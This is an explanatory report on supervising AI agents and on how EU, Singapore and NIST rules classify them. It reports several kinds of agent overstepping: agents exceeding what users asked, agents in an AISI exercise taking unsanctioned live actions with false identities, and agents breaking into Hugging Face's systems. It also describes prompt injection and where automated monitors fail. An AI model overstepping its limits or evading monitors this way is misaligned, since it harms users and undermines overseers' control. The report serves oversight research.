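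The boundary has to be in the right place, though, and users tend to widen it. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let it run some commands without asking. Many of these rules permitted practically any program. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a design that offers narrower permissions, such as sending e-mail only to addresses at one company. Participants granted such limited permissions 3.5 times as often as they did with the ordinary design.

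Even well-chosen permissions can't express everything the user wants. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed within their assigned workspace but did more there than anyone had asked. Suppose an employee asks an agent to file expenses for one trip. The agent needs access to her folder of old claims to copy her details, but with the same access it could "correct" a claim from last year, which she didn't ask for.

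### Reading the record afterwards

Reviewing a log after the run saves the person from waiting, but long logs are hard to check. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, using Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and shows its plan, actions and screenshots. Twelve employees of a large technology firm used it for three tasks at once. When the task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, 10 of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer, even though the participants could inspect the record and intervene.

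A log can also be wrong. When one participant ordered a pizza, the log listed three items in the basket and the participant believed it, although the browser showed two. The risk is greater when the agent writes its own summary, because it will leave out any mistake it doesn't notice.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then compared three ways of summarising a finished run. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the process and the most with a list of the task's requirements and how the agent had interpreted them. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent had approached the task reasonably. For a final study, the researchers built a new display around the requirements and the agent's assumptions. It reduced the time people took to find errors by 0.65 standard deviations but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. When people missed an error, they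 were more confident that the agent was right than with the old display. Each study had only 12 participants, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

Confidence was also misleading in a larger experiment, reported in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026). Thirty-six people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote correct code, sometimes introduced an error that made a check fail, and sometimes introduced one that the checks didn't detect. Participants readily identified faulty code when a check failed. They often missed the silent errors while feeling sure of their judgement, in some cases because they ran only generic checks that couldn't have revealed the problem.

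*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) reports that some developers who struggle to review an agent's code treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct. An employee who relies on the portal's green tick makes the same assumption. The tick shows that the form has no empty fields, but the portal may still accept a fare of 81 euros that should have been 18.

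### Automated monitors

A second model can check each action before it happens, without fatigue. Anthropic made this kind of check the default for most individual and team users of Claude Code in August 2026, and announced in October that it would extend the check to most of its apps. Actions flagged as risky are blocked, and Claude then usually looks for a safer way or asks the user.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor that checks an agent's proposed actions in up to two passes. The first pass is quick, gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. The second is slower and reasons about whatever the first flagged. The monitor receives the user's messages and the proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive excuse can't influence it.

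The full system blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. It let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. A request to tidy up a piece of work, for example, doesn't authorise erasing its history.

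As with fraud scoring, most of a monitor's blocks can be mistaken when dangerous actions are rare. If an agent takes 100,000 actions, 100 of them dangerous, a monitor that catches 83% of dangerous actions and wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless ones will block 83 dangerous actions and about 400 harmless ones. Only about one block in six is then justified, and a person alerted to every block might start to ignore the alerts. The harness therefore lets the agent try another route after a block, and calls for a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

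In the experiment with paid testers, the monitor blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six of the 116 that it missed. Using both would have blocked only 89.6%, and 110 dangerous commands would still have gone through. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that the monitor is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it still misses 11%.

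Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the monitor. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may approve actions manually when the work is riskier. All of these figures come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the results, though it also reports the unfavorable 17% figure and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

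### Interrupting and undoing

Some users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code approve all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupt rises from 5% to about 9%, where a turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop.

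Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from checking every action to watching and intervening, which is plausible but not established by the figures. If experienced users let the agent do more in each turn, they have more chances to interrupt it, so the rate per turn could rise even if they paid no more attention. Users also interrupted for different reasons. In 32% of cases they gave missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% they stopped Claude because it was slow, stuck or doing too much.

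The agent can also stop itself, as the submitter does when it asks whether a fare is 18 or 81 euros. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Asking helps only when the model detects its own uncertainty, so it won't catch a fare that the agent misreads with high confidence.

Interrupting a system depends on someone watching at the right moment. If the submitter acts every five seconds and the employee looks at the screen every ten minutes, she may find 120 new actions, including the one she would have stopped. Pressing a stop button also leaves the effects of earlier actions in place, so she may need to undo them.

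An agent's edits to a file with saved versions are easy to undo, as is a claim that the finance office hasn't processed, but a confidential e-mail can't be taken back once the recipient has read it. Anthropic used Claude to classify a sample of nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents, and only 0.8% were classified as irreversible. However, Claude had limited context, and about half of the calls were for software engineering, where saving old versions is routine. Many actions are also reversible only if someone notices the mistake in time. For example, delaying a payment by an hour helps only if somebody checks it during that hour.

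### Instructions planted by other people

An agent that reads web pages, documents or pictures takes in text that its user didn't write. The harness puts this material in the same prompt as the user's request, and the model processes all of it as tokens. Developers train models to give priority to the user, but the way models process tokens doesn't guarantee it. If a supplier's invoice contains an instruction addressed to AI agents, the model may follow it as if it were part of the task, a problem engineers call prompt injection.

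The drafter has this weakness too, but the employee can delete a strange sentence before she uses the draft. The submitter could change a bank account number or send a private document to a stranger. Checking each action may not help, because the person sees a request to attach a file but not the sentence that prompted it. An agent that reads more sources can be influenced by more people.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside company, to measure how often such attempts succeed. Trajectory Labs tested publicly available versions of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex from July 2026 in 72 situations, ten times each. A successful attempt would have caused irreversible harm in real use, such as fraud or a leak of sensitive data.

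| System | Automated monitor | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | On | 0% |
| Latest Claude models in Claude Code, on average | Off | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | On | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | Off | 19.03% |

Without the monitor, so few attempts succeeded against Claude that the monitor had almost nothing left to stop. In Codex, the monitor stopped about two-thirds of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. The comparison between companies needs care because Anthropic paid for the test, the attempts had originally been optimised against an older Claude model, and OpenAI has since updated its monitor. The test also left out the protections in both companies' browser extensions.

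Planted instructions may sometimes work even though none succeeded in the test. If an attempt tends to succeed or fail every time in the same situation, the test amounts to 72 independent trials, and a true success rate of up to about 4% could still produce no successes. Attackers can also keep changing their instructions until something works. Willison worries more about planted instructions than about accidental damage. Limited permissions help even when the model is fooled. For example, an agent that can pay only into the employee's registered account can't send the money elsewhere.

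### What developers disclose

Customers have little information for comparing these protections. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, February 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025, chosen from 95 candidates. To qualify, an agent had to work with little oversight, pursue complex goals, change its environment directly and handle varied tasks. It also had to be available to the public without programming, and either attract a lot of public interest or come from a major developer. The final list has 12 chat applications, five browser agents and 13 platforms for business workflows.

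For each agent, the researchers looked for 45 pieces of information, eight of them about safety. They found nothing public for 135 of the 240 safety entries (56%), compared with 17% of all 1,350 entries. Business platforms had the highest share of empty safety entries, at 66%, compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat applications.

Safety evaluations of the agent itself, as opposed to the model inside it, had been published for only four of the 30 systems: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Nearly all 30 relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families, so a fault in one family could affect many products. If a company uses one agent to check another, both may contain the same model.

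Twenty of the agents in the Index had a documented way to pause or stop them, and four that could act autonomously had none. Ten provided detailed records of their actions and reasoning. Staufer and colleagues placed browser agents at levels 4 and 5 of the scale by Feng and colleagues. Some of these agents gave users no easy way to steer them once they had started.

The Index records what developers disclose. The researchers read public documents, tried demonstrations where they could and invited corrections from the companies, but they didn't test how the agents behaved. A developer that runs thorough safety tests but publishes nothing could therefore look worse than one that publishes a long report about a poorly protected product. Developers gave substantive comments on only four of the 30 entries, so they may have left gaps they could have filled. The assistants released to the public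 in autumn 2026 came too late to be included.

### Two incidents in July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of those runs, all on the live internet and directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used false identities to press for its approval. The project's maintainer rejected the code. AISI has found no evidence of resulting harm.

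These runs can't show how often commercial products would take such actions, because AISI had deliberately switched off some safety filters and allowed open internet access, and in a number of runs a faulty task description implied that no permitted solution existed. But some agents took such actions even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. The incident shows that current models can go far beyond their task without anyone telling them to. It also shows the value of a human reviewer who has one important decision to make and good reason to be suspicious.

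In the other case, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during internal security tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the agents obtained limited private data there and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems. An unreleased research model did most of this, though agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also copied some private test data. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

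The agents ran without many of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products, so the break-in doesn't show that ChatGPT would do the same for an ordinary user. OpenAI later found that its production harness and instructions could make attempts to compromise infrastructure over 100 times rarer in a similar test. It also says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but it had improved its monitoring with hindsight from the incident, which makes this claim less impressive.

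The failure of oversight is more relevant to other organisations. In late May, about six weeks before the break-in, an internal team noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission, but the people who handled a related security problem in July didn't know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. Logs and observant colleagues are of little use unless someone has the duty and authority to stop the run. Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. Their review didn't cover the weeks when the earlier warnings appeared.

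### The case for bounded agents

People can still supervise agents. Both incidents involved difficult, open-ended security tasks, and most office work can have much tighter limits. Suppose the submitter has five functions: read a receipt, create a draft claim, attach a file, ask the employee a question and submit the claim. It can use only the employee's account, can't claim more than 500 euros and can't send e-mail. The finance office pays claims once a week and can cancel any claim before paying it.

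The worst single result is now a false claim of 500 euros, which someone has several days to catch. The employee only has to approve the submission, not all 300 steps, because no other step has an effect outside the draft. Before she approves it, the harness can show her each amount beside the receipt it came from. Checking ten receipts at ten seconds each takes less than two minutes. She then reviews a finished draft before it is used, roughly as she did with the drafter.

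The evidence gives some support for this design. People pushed back on plans far more often than on single commands, and they noticed errors much more readily when something made the failure visible. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, a 300-step task has two or three of them. A person could spend a minute on each, for a total of two or three minutes, while checking every step would take 50. But most of these findings come from programmers, and people in other jobs may respond differently.

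Reviewing only the important steps can miss a mistake made much earlier, in a step that looked harmless, such as reading the taxi receipt. The employee will catch it in the final check only if she compares the figures with the receipt, and she will catch an invented client meeting only if she also reads the justification. A spending limit of 500 euros per claim won't stop an agent from filing the same claim twice, so the limit should cover the total for a month.

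An agent with a general web browser and a bank login is much harder to supervise this way. Companies can end up with such an agent gradually, by letting the submitter answer e-mails and then letting it book the next trip. Feng and colleagues propose that outside bodies certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, and that developers renew the certificate whenever the agent gets a new tool or moves to a new environment. An employer can apply the same rule without a certificate by reassessing what the agent could do wrong each time its permissions grow.

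## How laws and standards classify these systems

The law imposes duties on those who build and use systems such as expense agents. Many of these duties apply only to software that counts as an AI system. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. Article 3(1) of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses almost the same words.

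### Article 3(1), phrase by phrase

All three expense systems run on machines, so they meet the first condition. The table applies the rest of the definition to them.

| Phrase in Article 3(1) | Scorer | Drafter | Submitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| "varying levels of autonomy" | Computes a score that nobody specified | Chooses its own wording | Chooses and takes most steps itself |
| "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | Only if it keeps learning in use | Only if it keeps learning in use | Arguably, if it saves notes and acts on them |
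| "explicit or implicit objectives" | A low loss on past claims | Text that fits the request | A filed claim |
| "infers … how to generate outputs" | Learned from labelled claims | Learned from text | Learned from text, recordings and rewards |
| "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | A prediction | Content | Decisions, and content in its e-mails |
| "can influence physical or virtual environments" | Through a clerk or a rule | Through the employee | Directly, in the portal |

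The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) require little autonomy. A system has enough if it produces an output from a person's input without the person specifying that output exactly. The scorer meets this requirement, even though a clerk acts on its scores. Adaptiveness is optional because the definition uses the word "may". Minimising a loss counts as an objective, so the scorer has one under the guidelines, although it has no goal on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale.

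The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system requires inference, which excludes most ordinary software. The Act doesn't cover programs that only execute rules written by people, but the European Commission does count expert systems, which draw conclusions from encoded knowledge. A single rule that rejects dinner expenses above 60 euros would probably fall outside the definition, though a program that combined hundreds of such rules to reach a conclusion might qualify.

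The scorer is hard to classify. The European Commission's guidelines list fraud detection trained on labelled transactions as an example of AI, but they also exclude some systems based on long-established methods, including logistic regression. That exclusion appears in a passage about speeding up or approximating mathematical optimisation, so it probably doesn't extend to a model that scores people's claims. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

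The four kinds of output overlap too. The European Commission accepts that content is technically a sequence of predictions or decisions, and explains that the Act lists it separately because generative AI is so common. The Commission also treats a recommendation as a decision once software applies it automatically. If an employer adds a rule that refuses every claim with a score above 0.9, the system now makes decisions, even though the model's output hasn't changed. The list doesn't mention actions, so the submitter's clicks have to count as decisions or as the effects of decisions, unless a court reads "such as" to allow a fifth kind of output.

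*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) argues that the last phrase, about influencing environments, distinguishes agents from models that only produce text. The wording gives this limited support, because the phrase applies to every AI system, and even a score can influence a payment through the clerk who reads it. All three expense systems probably meet the definition, but that alone creates few duties, since the European Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act.

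### Duties that depend on the use

The Act's strictest requirements, apart from its bans, apply to high-risk systems. Some are safety components of products that other EU laws regulate, such as medical devices. Others are used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as recruitment or credit scoring. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must manage its risks, document it and design it so that people can oversee it.

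Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. An approval button could formally satisfy part of this requirement even if the people pressing it rarely read the requests.

These categories don't depend on how agentic a system is. Nannini and colleagues classify an agent that screens job applicants as high-risk, but they classify an agent that reads invoices and triggers payments as high-risk only if it also assesses creditworthiness. The submitter would therefore probably avoid the high-risk rules, even if it could move money. The scorer might not, because Annex III also covers systems that employers use to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour. A company that used fraud scores to decide whom to discipline could be using a high-risk system, even though the model only outputs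 a number.

### Duties on general-purpose models

The Act also regulates general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks, regardless of which products use them. Their providers must document them, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties, including testing, risk management and reporting serious incidents. A model falls into this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations or if the Commission designates it.

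Training a language model takes roughly six calculations per parameter for each training token. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would need about 9 × 10²⁴ calculations, just below the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, it would need 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold. The total depends only on training, so it's the same whether the model drafts claims in a chat window or has access to a browser and a bank login.

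An expense agent can therefore involve three companies with separate duties. One provides the model, another builds the agent around it, and the employer uses the agent. The employer may know the most about what the agent can access, while the model's provider may know nothing about the portal.

### Where agents fit badly

The high-risk rules depend on a system's intended purpose, which its provider specifies. A scorer sold to check claims has a clear purpose, but a general computer-use agent can do almost anything its user asks. Suppose a company buys such an agent to book travel, and a manager then uses it to rank job applicants. Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. It is unclear whether one typed request amounts to such a change.

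Classifying agents by intended purpose or training compute can also miss differences in their permissions. An agent with five functions and a 500-euro limit is much safer than the same model with unrestricted access to a bank account, but both might have the same intended purpose and training compute. The Act's general duty to manage risk could account for this difference, but only for an agent already in the high-risk category.

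The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says that agents need no category of their own because the existing rules for systems and models cover them. It adds that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive when the Commission designates models with systemic risk. This partly answers the objection about training compute, although the Commission would have to make that judgement model by model. The Commission calls its views on agents "only preliminary".

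The European Commission writes that an agent "typically" qualifies as an AI system, which leaves some doubt about whether every agent does. MLex's *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* reports that a similar statement by Henna Virkkunen, the EU's digital chief, raised the same question. Nannini and colleagues conclude that agents meet every part of Article 3(1), but this partly follows from their definition of an agent as an AI system with extra features. The doubt has little practical importance for agents built on language models, because these clearly infer their outputs from input. It matters more for a hand-written program sold as an "agent".

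Nannini and colleagues recommend that providers focus less on the label and list everything the agent can do, what data it handles, which systems it connects to and whom it affects. For the submitter, this list would include reading an employee's mailbox, which brings in data protection law regardless of the AI Act. They also argue for restricting an agent's privileges outside the generative model. A spending limit in the harness fits this advice better than a prompt instruction to spend less than 500 euros, because planted instructions can't override it.

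The Act is harder to apply to agents that change in use. An agent that saves notes on past tasks may behave differently a year after its provider assessed it. The Act distinguishes changes that the provider planned for from substantial modifications, which can require a new assessment. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if changes in its behaviour can't be traced. They cite a prediction by The Future Society, a policy organisation, that technical standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". The standards may eventually clarify what providers must do, but they were still in draft in early 2026.

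### The dates and codes in the 2026 Omnibus

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties because standards and national authorities weren't ready. The main dates are now:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The definition of an AI system and the original list of banned practices |
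| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Disclosure and marking under Article 50 |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking by generators already on the market before August 2026, and new bans on sexual imagery |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for the high-risk uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products |

Most high-risk systems already on the market when the rules for them take effect are exempt until someone significantly changes their design. A developer that frequently gives its agent new tools may therefore lose the exemption quickly. Robots that count as machinery will mostly come under a separate machinery law. The Commission must add corresponding AI requirements to that law.

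The Omnibus also added the word "agentic" to the Act without defining it. A new annex has separate codes for symbolic AI and expert systems, non-generative machine learning, generative AI, and "emerging" technologies, which include agentic AI. The scorer falls under machine learning with structured data and the drafter under generative AI. The submitter is harder to place because the generative code covers systems built on general-purpose models, while the emerging code covers agentic AI but applies only to technologies that no other code covers.

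Some high-risk systems need an outside assessor, and these codes record which technologies each assessor is competent to examine. Although the codes resemble an official classification of the systems compared here, they serve only that narrow purpose and don't give agents extra duties.

### Disclosing and marking generated media

Article 50 requires providers to make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Providers must also mark generated text, images, sound and video in a form that software can detect. Organisations that use AI must visibly label deepfakes. They must do the same for generated text that they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

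The scorer produces nothing to mark. The drafter's text may need a machine-readable mark but no visible label, because an expense claim isn't a publication. An exception for systems that only assist with standard editing might apply if the drafter just corrects the employee's grammar. If the submitter e-mails the finance office, the clerk should be able to tell that an AI system wrote the message.

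In June 2026, the European Commission published a code of practice with practical guidance on marking and labelling AI-generated content (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). One part covers marking by providers, and the other covers visible labels by organisations that use AI (Wilson Sonsini, *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice*, 2026). The marking and labelling duties are binding, but the code is voluntary, and according to the European Parliament and Council, following it doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance.

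A mark is more useful if it survives ordinary handling. A note in an image file's metadata is lost when someone takes a screenshot of the image. A watermark hidden in the pixels can survive a screenshot, but cropping, compression or tampering may weaken it.

Text is harder to mark because there are fewer places to hide a signal. One method uses a secret key to favour half of the vocabulary at each step. Ordinary text contains about 50% favoured tokens, and marked text might contain 70%. A detector counts the favoured tokens, g, among the T tokens in the text and calculates how far the count is above chance:

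z = (g − 0.5T) / √(0.25T)

A marked 200-token claim would have about 140 favoured tokens, so z would be 5.7. With a detection threshold of 4, ordinary text would trigger a false alarm only about once in 30,000 times. If the employee rewrote half of the tokens, the count would fall to about 120 and z to 2.8, so the detector would miss the claim. An 800-token text with half its tokens rewritten would still score 5.7. The hardest texts to identify are therefore short and edited, as many expense claims are. Amounts and dates are also hard to watermark, because the generator can't replace 18 euros with a favoured number.

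A finance office could catch some forgeries by checking uploaded receipts for marks, but a missing mark wouldn't show that a receipt was real, because the forger could have removed it or used a generator that never added one.

The Omnibus goes beyond marking requirements and, from December 2026, bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. For providers, the ban covers systems intended to produce such material, as well as systems without reasonable safeguards where such output is foreseeable and reproducible. A provider therefore can't rely on intended use alone and has to consider what its system could produce, even though it can't list every possible image.

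### Singapore's framework and NIST's standards

Singapore and the United States address agents more directly, through voluntary guidance and standards. Singapore released its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) quotes the framework's working definition, which covers systems that use AI agents to plan and carry out several steps towards a set goal. The definition includes the submitter but not the scorer or the drafter. It would probably also exclude a fixed workflow that calls a language model, because a programmer planned the steps.

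The framework asks organisations to assess and limit an agent's risks before they use it, make specific people accountable, apply technical controls throughout the agent's life, and help users act responsibly. A company following it would restrict the submitter's access, decide who answers for a false claim, test the agent before and after launch, and tell employees what to check. The framework addresses permissions more directly than the EU's categories do, but complying with it is voluntary.

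The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. It supports industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work with other software, and research on agents' security and identity. An identity standard could, for example, let the expense portal check whether a claim came from an agent, which employee the agent was acting for and what she had authorised it to do. Singapore's framework gives organisations guidance on managing their agents, whereas NIST's initiative mainly concerns technical rules that agents and other software could share. Companies don't have to follow such standards unless a law or contract requires it.

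Raji and Bashir describe Singapore's framework as apparently the only formal one dedicated to agentic AI and note that neither the EU nor the United States has an equivalent. NIST's initiative is consistent with this because it is a programme for developing standards, not yet a governance framework. Raji and Bashir also criticise Singapore's framework for lacking a generally accepted definition of an agent, though the framework states that no consensus exists.

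NIST also has an older, voluntary AI Risk Management Framework that covers AI in general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that this framework and the EU Act, which both match safeguards to a system's overall risk, should engage more with the properties of agents, such as their autonomy and generality. For example, the submitter may stay in the same EU risk category when its employer gives it a bank login, even though it could then do far more harm.
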